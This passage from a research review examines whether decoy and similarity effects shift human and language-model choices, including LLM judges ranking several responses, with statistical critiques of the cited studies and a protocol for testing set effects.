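People showed an attraction effect (p = 0.01). In the fitted model, the decoy multiplied their odds of choosing the target by about 1.4. The twins showed no significant effect, and their estimate was slightly in the opposite direction (p = 0.10). Overall, the twins also chose the target far more often than people did, which left less room for a decoy to increase its share.

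Neither group showed a compromise effect. Adding the extreme option did not significantly change how often people chose the target (p = 0.38), and it significantly reduced how often the twins did (p < 0.001). But the analysis used the target's share of all choices, whereas Simonson and Tversky measured its share relative to its original rival. The twins may therefore have chosen the target less often because many of them chose the extreme option.

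An unplanned analysis showed a compromise effect among people who took longer to decide. A twin has no decision time of its own, and its human counterpart's decision time did not predict the twin's behaviour.

Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" among the ways twins distort human behaviour. The missing attraction effect would fit that description, but it doesn't show that the underlying model is immune to decoys. A model prompted to imitate a particular shopper may choose differently from one asked to evaluate options itself.

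### Remembered decoy examples

Descriptions of the attraction effect are common in textbooks, research papers and marketing articles, and language models learn from such material. A model given Ariely's subscription question might choose the combined subscription because it has learned the published result, even if the print-only option doesn't otherwise affect its choice.

Changing the numbers prevents a model from recalling a particular example, but it may still recognise the pattern of two options with a trade-off and a third that is slightly worse than one of them. Itzhak and colleagues replaced most of Huber and colleagues' products and took prices from store websites, but kept the format of a price beside a quality rating. Valkanova and Yordanov used job candidates, but psychologists had been publishing decoy experiments with candidates since 1996. Recognition could also weaken the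 effect if the model treats the prompt as a trick question and avoids the target.

The clearest sign that memory matters is another experiment by Peng and colleagues, which tested defaults instead of decoys. They gave 600 people and their twins the original wording of a well-known question about organ donation. Some were told that they were already donors and could opt out, and others that they were not donors and could opt in. In the published result, far more people are donors when they have to opt out. The twins in this experiment also showed a large difference, but the people showed no significant one. When donation was the default, 88% of twins and 61% of people were donors.

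Peng and colleagues also used a question about green energy, but changed the names of the companies. People followed the default in this question, but the effect was not significant among the twins (p = 0.08). The twins reproduced the famous result only with the original wording, where their human counterparts did not. Memory is not the only possible explanation, because the two questions concern different subjects and a model might still recognize a question after only the company names change. A better test would give one model both the original decoy questions and new ones with the same trade-offs.

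The twins showed no attraction effect with the newly written products, even though the options followed the usual decoy pattern. So if the twins recognised the pattern, that was not enough to produce the effect. The studies also differed in their models, prompts and products, so the comparison does not establish that memory caused the earlier positive results.

### Option order and near-certain answers

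The studies also differ in how they controlled the order of the options and calculated choice shares.

| Study | Options | Order | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and colleagues | New prices in the usual format | Every order of the options | Answers pooled across prompts |
| Valkanova and Yordanov | New candidates in the usual pattern | Every order of the candidates | Letter probabilities for GPT-3.5, repeated answers for GPT-4 |
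| Xie and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Prompts about choice probabilities |
| Peng and colleagues | Newly written | Varied the order of the three purchases | One answer from each twin for each type of choice |

Presenting the options in every order prevents a preference for the first or last position from favouring the target on average, but it doesn't make the model's answers less dependent on order. In the recruiting prompts, GPT-4's probability of choosing the target was often near 0 or near 1, depending on the order. For the nursing job, adding the decoy raised that probability from near 0 to almost 1 in one of the orders.

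A 50% share is hard to interpret. If two candidates are shown in both orders, a model that always chooses the first one gives each candidate 50%. A person who is torn between the two might also choose each half the time, but the model's answer in either order is completely predictable.

Near-certain answers can also make the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose GPT-4 always chooses the target in one of the two orders without a decoy and in four of the six orders with one, and never in the others. The target's share then rises from 50% to 67%. With 600 answers in each condition, this difference would look overwhelming in a standard test, which treats every answer as a separate observation. But when an answer is predictable, repeating the prompt 100 times adds little information. The evidence comes from only two prompts without the decoy and six with it, all about one job.

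Using GPT-3.5's letter probabilities avoids random variation between samples but doesn't increase the number of jobs. When Valkanova and Yordanov tested gender and warnings, they compared averages across jobs, which is more cautious, but six jobs is a small sample.

For the tuned models, Itzhak and colleagues usually took the model's most likely answer to each prompt. The shares therefore measure how often the model chose an option across prompts with different prices and wordings, not across repeated runs of the same prompt. A score of 0.38 means that the share of prompts in which the model chose the target was 38 percentage points higher with a decoy than without one. A different range of prices could produce a different score for the same model, because it would change how many of the choices were close before the decoy was added.

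Peng and colleagues found that twins differ too little from one another, so the 501 twins probably provide less independent evidence than 501 people would.

### Tests of 2026 models

Searches in October 2026 found no decoy test with attribute tables for the leading models of that year. Recent work shows that the order of options still affects models' choices. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two qualities a future update should improve, and found that swapping their order changed the winner in 18.8% of cases for GPT-5.6-Terra and 46.2% for Claude-Sonnet-5. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models increasingly favour options near the start of a list as the list gets longer, even when the options are numbered in reverse.

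Other features of a prompt also change what models choose. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model was more likely to choose a premium product when the prompt described the purchase as pleasurable rather than useful. Calling it a special treat instead of a normal purchase had the largest effect. A LessWrong post, *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, describes 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The models tended to choose a likely small gain over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the unlikely one when asked separately. These results make it unsafe to assume that newer models give each option one fixed value, but they are not evidence of an attraction effect, because neither experiment added a third option.

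The closest recent test is *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), which studies Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. The researchers gave Jev texts such as messages from bank customers and asked it to choose the label that fitted best. They published their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. For each text, they measured how adding a third label changed the odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one.

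Every kind of added label shifted the odds by more than they varied between repeated identical calls, even a label from an unrelated subject that received at most 0.1% of the probability. When the added label resembled the wrong one, the odds moved toward the correct label by about 10%. This similarity effect contradicts the researchers' prediction of an attraction effect, in which the wrong label would have gained. A label that resembled the correct one had no detectable effect when it came last.

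The researchers also added a paraphrase of the wrong label, much like the second bus in the transport example.

| Label | Before | After | Prediction under Luce's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66% | 64% | 49% |
| Wrong | 34% | 24% | 26% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | – | 12% | 26% |

Elimination by aspects predicts that the correct label would stay at 66% and the two wrong labels would get about 17% each. The correct label came close to that prediction, but the paraphrase got only about a third of the probability that went to the two wrong labels, rather than half, so Jev treated it as a partial substitute.

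The order of the labels affected the size of these changes. The similarity effect was nearly twice as large when the added label came first as when it came last. Rajput and colleagues almost eliminated the influence of other options by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label, but choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than the original method.

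Unlike job candidates, labels have no listed attributes, and a label that resembles another is not necessarily dominated by it. Each text also has a correct label, while two candidates with opposite strengths may be equally good. The failed attraction prediction is therefore little evidence of what would happen if one option were visibly worse than another.

### From attribute tables to written answers

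In the nursing prompt, a model can tell that the target dominates the decoy by comparing two pairs of numbers: 3 years against 2, and 6 against 5. Dominance is harder to see between written responses, such as answers about the parking fine, because their attributes aren't laid out in a table.

In experiments by Frederick and colleagues, removing the numbers usually eliminated the attraction effect in people. But according to Valkanova and Yordanov, a 1999 hiring experiment still found the effect when people evaluated candidates on video, without numerical data. None of the language-model studies with products or candidates compared numbers with richer descriptions.

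A language model may compare two long answers point by point more easily than a hurried reader, which would make it clearer when one dominates the other. Or it may form an overall impression of each answer and miss a small omission. Results from attribute tables don't show which is more likely. Experiments with whole texts, such as the medical ones in Liu and He's *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (2024), are more relevant to ranked responses.

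## People judging several texts at once

Several studies have asked people to judge sets of search results, medical texts or machine translations, but few kept two items the same while changing the rest of the set. The experiment closest to ranking model responses found a large shift toward a document when a similar but weaker one was present. However, it did not compare this result with judgments of a pair alone, which would be needed to confirm an attraction effect.

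### Decoys on search-result pages

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, looked for decoys that had turned up by chance in search results. They used logs from three laboratory studies in which people researched 24 topics with commercial Chinese-language search engines. One document counted as a decoy for another if it met three conditions:

- Its text was among the most similar 1% of pairs on that topic, without being nearly identical.
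- Outside assessors had rated it substantially less relevant.
- It appeared within five positions of the other document.

The top ten results contained 2,317 such pairs, or nearly one per query. Documents that resembled a target but had no decoy served as controls.

| Study | Clicks on targets | Clicks on controls | Odds of a click with a decoy, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| THUIR2016 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 1.4 times as high |
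| THU-KDD | 22.7% | 20.7% | 1.2 times as high |
| THUIR2018 | 30.6% | 17.5% | 2.4 times as high |

The raw difference was significant only in the third study. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for a document's position, the search task and the user, it was significant in all three. Users also rated targets 0.14 to 0.36 points more useful on a scale from 0 to 4. This partly repeats the first finding, because any document a user didn't click received a 0.

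The adjustment left out the documents' own relevance, which is a serious gap. A document can be a target only if it is much more relevant than something near it, so targets come from the more relevant results. A control could be up to two levels less relevant than the target it was matched with, on scales of only four or five levels. People may have clicked on targets more often because the targets were more relevant.

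In the third study, the association appeared mostly in the three easier search tasks and almost vanished in the three harder ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that hard tasks make people think more carefully, which protects them from decoys. Alternatively, people may be less able to tell that one document is worse than another when the topic is hard. With only six tasks, the difference could also come from something else about the topics.

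The study tested whether documents with a weaker neighbour get more attention. Even with better controls, its logs could not show whether the neighbour changes people's preference between two other documents, because the definition of a decoy includes no competitor and a user can click on several results or none.

### Ranking three documents

Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, ran a controlled experiment in which paid online workers ranked three documents by relevance to a topic. The experiment used 50 sets of documents from each of three collections, which contained web pages, medical articles and news reports. In every set, expert assessors had judged document A relevant and document B irrelevant. The third document was either C, which resembled B but matched the topic's keywords less well, or D, an irrelevant document unlike both A and B.

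Workers put B first 12% of the time when D was in the set and 35% of the time when C replaced D. A was the most common first choice in both conditions. Eickhoff reports no significance test for the change.

These numbers limit the ratio of B's first places to A's. With C present, A took at most 65% of first places, so the ratio was at least 0.54. With D present, B took 12% and A took more of the remaining 88% than D did, so the ratio was at most 0.27. The ratio was therefore at least roughly twice as high with C present as with D. If the 150 sets behaved alike, this violates IIA, whatever A's exact shares were.

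The results can't show whether regularity was violated, because no workers saw A and B alone. The selection rules required C to be a weaker match than B but set no limit on D, so D may have been a stronger rival. In the example below, only the 12% and the 35% are Eickhoff's figures.

| Choice set | A | B | Third document |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 65% | 35% | – |
| A, B and the unrelated D | 65% | 12% | 23% |
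| A, B and the similar C | 65% | 35% | 0% |

Here C has no effect. Some workers misjudge A, and most of those workers prefer D to B. The results could look the same as Eickhoff's even if every worker had a fixed order of preference. A group that ranked only A and B would have settled the question. The full rankings might also settle it, since fixed preferences imply that B ranks above A equally often in both conditions. But Eickhoff reports how often each document received each rank, not how often B ranked above A.

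The experiment also never placed the decoy beside A, so it can't show that choices shift toward whichever answer the decoy is beside. Because A was the right answer, the result was a rise in errors. But two answers to the parking-fine question can both be good, and readers may respond differently in that case.

In a larger test with 4,500 topic-document pairs, labels from the three-way ranking matched the experts' labels 71% of the time, compared with 79% when workers labelled one document at a time. The drop can't be attributed to decoys alone, because workers in the two conditions did different tasks.

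### Credibility ratings for medical texts

Liu and He's 2024 experiment compared how people and language models judged the credibility of information about COVID-19, some of it false. Different groups of people saw the texts with and without a decoy, which was a more obvious piece of misinformation. The researchers then repeated the experiment with language models, using the same material.

Both people and models showed a decoy effect, but the models showed it across more of the topics and conditions. The larger and newer models were better at telling credible information from misinformation, but they were also more likely to give a false text a higher rating when a more obviously false one was present. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence of how today's models would do against people.

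This experiment varied the set of texts, which makes it more informative than the search logs. But a text's rating can rise without changing any reader's ranking. If a reader rates a misleading article 3 out of 7 by itself and 4 beside an absurd one, the misleading article still ranks below a sound article rated 6. The relevant measure for ranked responses is how often the misleading article moves above the sound one.

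### Five translations at a time

The largest body of human rankings of machine-written text comes from WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. According to WMT (2016), annotators ranked whole sentences in ten yearly campaigns, until the organisers began to introduce direct assessment, in which annotators score translations instead of ranking them. In 2010, each annotator saw a source sentence, a human reference translation and the output of five randomly chosen systems, then ranked the five outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. The organisers split each ranking into ten pairs, much as OpenAI later did with the rankings for InstructGPT.

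Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, compared five-way rankings with direct comparisons of two translations. They chose two English-to-Czech systems, CU-Bojar and CU-Tecto, that had appeared together in 81 of those rankings. Six people, including the main developers of both systems, then judged the same 63 sentences without knowing which system had produced which translation.

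| Format | Judgements | CU-Bojar better | CU-Tecto better | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five translations | 81 | 29 | 37 | 15 |
| Two translations | 378 | 125 | 118 | 135 |

Among judgements that expressed a preference, CU-Tecto won 56% in the five-way format and 49% in pairs. This 7-point gap is not good evidence of a set effect, because chance could easily produce it with only 66 preferences in the five-way format. The annotators also differed between formats, and the other three translations varied from one ranking to the next. The comparison tested whether the two formats give the same winner, but neither gave a clear one because the six annotators rarely agreed (all six gave the same verdict on 24% of sentences).

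Annotators were not very consistent, even with themselves. The agreement scores that Bojar and colleagues report for the 2010 language pairs, excluding comparisons with the reference, imply that an annotator who judged the same pair of translations twice gave the same verdict about 73% of the time. Two different annotators agreed about 63% of the time. One annotator ranked identical Czech sentences from two systems second and fifth, then fifth and fourth on another occasion. Any effect of the other texts in a set would have to be distinguished from this inconsistency.

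Agreement also fell as sentences got longer. Different annotators agreed reasonably well only on sentences of up to ten words, but the median sentence had 20. Bojar and colleagues recommended showing fewer translations at once. An annotator ranking several chatbot answers may have to keep track of hundreds of words in each.

### Scores that depend on the other systems

A system's official WMT score could depend on which texts it was compared with, even if those texts didn't affect how annotators judged it. The score was the share of all pairwise comparisons that a system won or tied, including those against the human reference, so a system compared with the reference more often would lose more often. In the English-to-German data, such systems tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.43), but the correlation across all language pairs was only −0.11, and in Spanish-to-English it was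 positive.

Similar systems caused a different problem, because they often tie with one another and the official score counted a tie as a success. By that measure, CU-Bojar beat another system, PC-Trans, by 65.6% to 62.1%. When Bojar and colleagues counted only outright wins, PC-Trans led by 49.4% to 45.0%. CU-Bojar had tied far more often, perhaps because several entrants used similar methods. Near copies take first places from each other, but under the official score they could also raise each other's scores by tying. Both problems come from how the organisers counted the comparisons, so they are closer to violations of Arrow's condition than of IIA.

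WMT later had annotators rank each distinct translation once and gave the same rank to every system that produced it. This removed exact copies from the choice set but not near copies.

Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, looked for contradictions in the pooled pairwise judgements from 25 WMT tasks. In 16 of the tasks, the majority verdicts formed at least one cycle, in which system A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the 2010 French-to-English task, even the best possible ordering of the systems contradicted 61 judgements.

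Cycles suggest that a single strength score per system doesn't fit the data well, but they don't show that the choice set changed anyone's preferences. A single ranking of five translations can't contain a cycle, so every cycle arose when Lopez combined different people's rankings of different sentences. The French-to-English task also averaged fewer than 30 comparisons per pair of systems, few enough that chance can easily reverse the majority between two similar systems.

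More recent work on translation has moved toward showing annotators fewer translations at once. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compared annotators who marked errors in one translation at a time with others who saw two side by side. Those who saw two agreed with one another more. Since nobody saw a third translation, the study can't show whether adding one would change how annotators order the other two.

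### Several answers to one question

When people choose among answers to a question, the number of answers matters as well as their content. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the impact of cognitive biases in question answering systems*, had people pick the best answer from a list. People strongly favored answers near the top, and more so when there were more answers to read.

Even when the order is random, this bias can change how often one answer is chosen relative to another. Suppose that people who judge on quality choose A three times as often as B, while others pick whatever is in a favoured position. If 10% choose by position when there are two answers, A gets 72.5% and B gets 27.5%, a ratio of 2.6. If two answers as good as B are added, and the longer list raises the share who choose by position to 30%, A gets 42.5% and B about 19%, a ratio of 2.2. IIA fails, although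 the new answers haven't changed how good anyone thinks A or B is. An experimenter who compares a pair with a larger set could mistake this for a small similarity or repulsion effect. Comparing sets of equal size, with different third answers, avoids the problem.

Searches in October 2026 found no controlled test of attraction or compromise effects in which people ranked chatbot responses. The searches covered decoy effects in relevance judgements and studies of WMT's five-way rankings, but not the literature on human rankings of model responses, so such a test may exist.

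Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no settled preference before they are asked and construct one from whatever stands out at the time, which is a reason to expect some effect. Someone who has never considered whether an answer about a parking fine should be complete or easy to read has to decide on the spot. Seeing a worse version of the complete answer, or a much longer one, gives that person a basis for the choice, but someone who always wants the full rules has less need of it.

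The evidence for this argument comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one annotator's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 14 of these as constructed preferences. In one, an annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They classified 25 others as "non-attitudes", where the annotator had no real preference to report. In one of these, the annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

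These figures don't show how common constructed preferences are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also relied on their own reading of the content to separate the two categories, so a changed score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude, while one for a controversial reply usually counts as a constructed preference. They did not vary which other responses an annotator saw, so the changes don't measure set effects.

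The distinction still matters when designing such a measurement. Annotators who construct a preference from what is on the screen could all shift their choices in the same direction when a decoy appears. Annotators with no preference, if they answer at random, would make the choice shares more equal and a real shift harder to detect. Asking some annotators to judge the same set twice would help show how much of the disagreement is random.

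## Language-model judges ranking several responses

An experimenter can show a language model the same two responses thousands of times and change only the third, but few researchers have done this. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test in an appendix, where swapping the third response reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. A judge whose answers vary slightly from run to run would produce similar numbers even if the third response had no influence.

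### Swapping the third response

The judges were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta. The responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses to each prompt, here called A, B, C and D. Each judge ranked A, B and C, then A, B and D. Tripathi and colleagues counted a reversal when the judge put A above B in one set and B above A in the other. They kept A and B in the same positions in both sets, so a preference for certain positions could not cause a reversal by itself.

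| Judge | Order of the responses | Reversals, overall quality | Reversals, instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | A and B first | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Third response first | 17.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | A and B first | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Third response first | 13.5% | 11.0% |

Reversals were more common when the third response came first. This may be because Llama 3 processes text from left to right. When A and B come first, the model processes both before it reaches C or D, so the third response can only affect the final comparison. When C or D comes first, it can also affect how the model represents A and B. But this order also moves A and B from the first two positions to the last two, which could make the judge less consistent for other reasons.

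The test can't distinguish attraction, compromise and similarity effects, because C and D were simply the other two responses in the dataset. Tripathi and colleagues did not check whether either was dominated, extreme or similar to A or B. They also counted reversals in both directions together, so the results don't show whether some kinds of third response tend to help A. The judges never ranked A and B alone, so regularity can't be tested.

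Intransitivity refers to cycles among pairwise judgements, such as those in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The reversals labelled "intransitivity" in the appendix table are a different failure.

### Reversals expected from noise alone

Suppose a judge puts A above B with probability p, whatever the third response is. Two independent rankings disagree if the first has A above B and the second has B above A, or the other way round, so

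P(reversal) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The judge reverses the order in 9.5% of cases if p is 0.95, and in 18% if p is 0.90. Working backwards from each result for overall quality gives the consistency p at which noise alone would explain it.

| Judge and order | Observed reversals | p that would produce them |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, A and B first | 7.1% | 0.96 |
| 8B, A and B first | 10.5% | 0.94 |
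| 70B, third response first | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| 8B, third response first | 17.0% | 0.91 |

A judge like this satisfies IIA. In the earlier Plackett–Luce example, A had strength 2 and B had strength 1, so A ranked above B two thirds of the time in every set. Two rankings from that model would disagree about A and B 44% of the time. Tripathi and colleagues treat each reversal as sensitivity to the choice set, but that is justified only if the judge would have kept the same order when shown an identical set again. The appendix does not report any test in which the judge ranked the same set twice.

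In practice, p varies between prompts, which lowers the expected number of reversals for a given average p. Suppose a judge is completely consistent on 80% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 20%. It gives its usual order 90% of the time on average, but it reverses 10% of pairs rather than the 18% expected if p were 90% for every pair. An average consistency measured on other data therefore gives only a rough upper limit on reversals, and measuring the noise requires repeated judgments of the actual sets.

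Other studies suggest that noise of this size is common. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed six judges the same pairs of responses twice, with some randomness in the judges' output. On pairs from preference datasets, GPT-4o, the most consistent judge, changed its verdict in 7.5% of cases, and GPT-4 Turbo, the least consistent, in 14.4%. On factual questions, where one answer was usually clearly better, no judge changed its verdict in more than 3% of cases. The six judges did not include Llama 3, and they chose between two responses rather than ranking three.

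Newer models also give different verdicts when they judge the same pair more than once. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged several hundred pairs three times each. All three verdicts matched for 86.8% of pairs with Opus and 84.5% with Sonnet. If two of the three verdicts matched in all the remaining pairs, two randomly chosen verdicts on the same pair would differ about 9% of the time for Opus and 10% for Sonnet. Some of these differences are between a win and a tie, so complete reversals are rarer.

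Independent noise can't produce a reversal rate above 50%, the maximum of 2p(1 − p). In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of two responses, and their judges, from four families of older open-weight models, reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs. Position must therefore have influenced those judges. The rates from Tripathi and colleagues are far below 50%.

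### When the judge's output is fixed

Noise could explain the reversals if the software drew each word at random according to the model's probabilities. If it always took the most likely word, the same prompt should have given the same ranking every time, and every reversal must have come from replacing C with D.

The appendix doesn't state which method Tripathi and colleagues used for the rankings. In their main experiments, they read the probabilities of the possible verdicts directly, which avoids random sampling. If they did the same here, the formula for noise doesn't apply, and the 7% to 17% are changes caused by the third response.

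But those changes could still be arbitrary. If a judge finds A and B almost equally good, any change to the prompt might reverse their order, including a rewording of C. Rajput and colleagues observed this sensitivity in a small Qwen model used for comparison with Jev. The model always gave the same output for the same prompt, but adding a label typically changed the odds between the two main labels by a factor of two to three. Repeating an identical set would show no noise in such a model. To find a systematic effect, an experimenter has to know how the third responses differ and check whether the order of A and B shifts in the predicted direction across many prompts.

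### Ranking multiple-choice answers

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, had five models rank the answer options of multiple-choice questions instead of written responses. The 1,140 questions came from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. For each question, the models ranked all four options, then ranked the remaining three after the researchers removed one. The researchers set the randomness of the models' output to zero.

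To compare the two orders of the remaining options, the researchers calculated

similarity = 1 − MED / 2n,

where MED is the smallest number of edits that turns one order into the other and n is the number of options. If removing an option never changed how a model ordered the others, the score would be 100%.

| Model | Correct answer removed | A wrong answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.7–81.3% |
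| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.5% | 69.7–71.5% |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 57.9% | 74.6–76.7% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 55.5% | 74.1–75.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 49.7% | 64.9–67.1% |

Zhao and colleagues give random baselines for two of their other tests but not for this one. If n is 3 and each edit inserts or deletes one option, random orders would score 67%. Of the six possible orders, one matches the original, four require two edits and one requires four, for an average of two edits. Llama-3-70B scored no higher than this baseline even when the missing option was a wrong answer, and all five models scored below it when the correct answer was missing. Instability alone wouldn't push scores as far below chance as Llama's 49.7%, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain the low score.

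A model can also get a low score because it has no preference among the wrong answers. A model that always puts the correct answer first and orders the rest at random would score 83% when a wrong answer is removed, because the two remaining wrong answers would swap places half the time. It would score 67% when the correct answer is removed, because only randomly ordered answers would remain. GPT-4o's scores are close to both figures, so it may have had no stable order for the wrong answers. Its scores are therefore weak evidence that it would reverse its ranking of two responses when it clearly preferred one.

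Removing an option also moves the later ones up a place, which could matter because the same models were sensitive to position. When the researchers swapped the order of the two options in a pair, the preferred option changed in 17% of pairs for Qwen-1.5-110B and 33% for GPT-4o, with the other models in between.

### Position bias in longer lists

Position bias seems to grow with the number of responses. Ye and colleagues measured how often a judge chose the same response after the order changed. With two responses, the rate ranged from 57% for ChatGPT to 83% for Claude 3.5. With three or four, most of the six judges were below 50%. Longer lists would lower the rate even if the bias were no stronger, because a judge choosing at random would pick the same response twice half the time from two responses but only a quarter of the time from four.

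Position bias can look like an effect of adding a third response. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the judge treats whichever response comes first as if it were 1.5 times as strong. When A comes first in a pair, it wins 60% of the time. If the experimenter then puts C first, neither A nor B has the advantage, and A gets only 50% of the choices that go to A or B. This drop of 10 percentage points would occur whatever C contained.

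Showing the responses in every order would fix that problem, but it wouldn't remove all the influence of position. Suppose a judge chooses on quality 80% of the time and picks a random position the other 20%. When it chooses on quality, it picks A three times as often as B, never picks a weak C, and picks a strong C 60% of the time.

| Third response | A | B | C | A-to-B ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
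| Weak | 67% | 27% | 7% | 2.5 |
| Strong | 31% | 15% | 55% | 2.1 |

A strong C takes many of the quality-based choices but none of the random ones that go to A and B. Random choices then make up a larger share of the choices A and B receive, which makes the split between them more even. Comparing sets of equal size therefore avoids the problem only if the third responses are about equally good.

Longer lists may also increase the influence of the other options. Rajput and colleagues kept two class labels in the first two positions and added unrelated labels after them. The odds between the first two typically shifted by a factor of about 1.3 with 4 labels in total and about 2.8 with 255. Rankings of model responses rarely include more than nine, so the smaller figure is more relevant.

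### Adding a response from a related model

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the similarity effect with complete responses. They took 200 English prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, and collected answers from eight inexpensive models. Answers A and C came from related models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and answer B came from an unrelated one. To control for the strength of the third response, they replaced C with D, an answer from another developer's model that was about as strong as C's.

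The judges were DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. They chose the best response from each set, and every response appeared once in each position. The measure of the effect was

δ = ln[P(B) / P(A)] with C − ln[P(B) / P(A)] with D.

Under IIA, δ is zero. A positive value means C took relatively more choices from A, the response it resembled. Across the four judges, δ averaged 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.16. The odds of choosing B over A were therefore about 10% higher with C than with D.

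That result pools choices from all the prompts, and pooling can produce a similarity effect that doesn't exist on any single prompt. Suppose the judge follows Luce's rule exactly, and responses A and C both have strength 3 on a coding prompt and 1 on a cooking prompt. B has strength 1 on the coding prompt and 3 on the cooking prompt, and D has strength 1 on both.

| Prompt | Third response | A | B | B-to-A ratio |
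|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | C (related to A) | 43% | 14% | 0.33 |
| Coding | D (unrelated) | 60% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Cooking | C (related to A) | 20% | 60% | 3.00 |
| Cooking | D (unrelated) | 20% | 60% | 3.00 |
| Both, pooled | C (related to A) | 31% | 37% | 1.18 |
| Both, pooled | D (unrelated) | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |

On each prompt, the ratio is the same with C as with D. But C is strongest on the prompt where A is strongest, so it takes choices from A where A would otherwise be chosen most often.

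When Bakshi and colleagues compared the choices within each prompt, the average similarity effect fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Among the four judges, the effect was 0.12 for both GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, with intervals above zero. The estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 were −0.04 and −0.10, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

The judges only picked a favourite, so the experiment doesn't show whether C changed how they would have ranked A against B. It may also underestimate the effect of true near-duplicates, because answers from two versions of Llama are less alike than an answer and its paraphrase.

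The same researchers looked for the effect among people in the PRISM ratings, where 1,396 participants scored up to four responses on one screen. PRISM drew the models at random, so some sets included two versions of one model. The shift of 0.17 was in the direction of a similarity effect, but its interval included zero (−0.06 to 0.39). The shift was clear only for Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, at 0.40. Models of different sizes from one family showed almost no shift.

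### How other responses change a rating

The quality of the surrounding responses can also affect a judge's ratings. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models rated answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Mistral-7B rated an answer higher when the other answers shown were all correct than when it saw the answer alone, and lower when the others were all wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings barely changed. Averaging ratings across these judges could cancel out the shifts. As with the credibility ratings of medical texts, a change in ratings doesn't necessarily change the ranking.

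*Judged in Company* (2026) reports that verdicts on separate items depend on which others are in the same prompt, even when the items aren't rival responses. Developers often judge many items in one prompt to save money.

Seeing several responses together can nevertheless help a judge. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) tested small models on sets of four to eight responses. Putting the responses in one prompt improved the judge's top choice in two collections, made little difference in a third and worsened it in a fourth.

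A judge that scores each response in a separate prompt can't show a set effect, because the prompt doesn't include the other responses. For the same reason, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) excludes typical reward models from the five of its nine bias tests that change the order of the responses or refer to them by label. Separate scoring may also make judges less sensitive to style. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing response in a pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, judges switched to it in about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of cases with separate scores. But separate scoring may miss small differences between good responses.

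### Tests with current models

A short search of preprints found no experiment in which a judge ranked complete responses with and without a dominated or extreme one. The search found only one experiment that added a similar response, by Bakshi and colleagues, and none of its four judges was a flagship model. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 judged only pairs in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, so their results give a noise level for current models but do not measure how a third response affects their judgments.

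## Experiments that add a response to a fixed pair

An experimenter can test for set effects among written answers by keeping two responses fixed, changing the third, and recording how often the judge prefers each of the fixed two. This protocol uses the parking-fine example, in which response A scores 8 for completeness and 3 for readability, and response B scores 3 for completeness and 8 for readability. It suits both human and LLM judges, but people, unlike LLMs given each prompt separately, may remember a pair they have already judged.

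### Writing the responses

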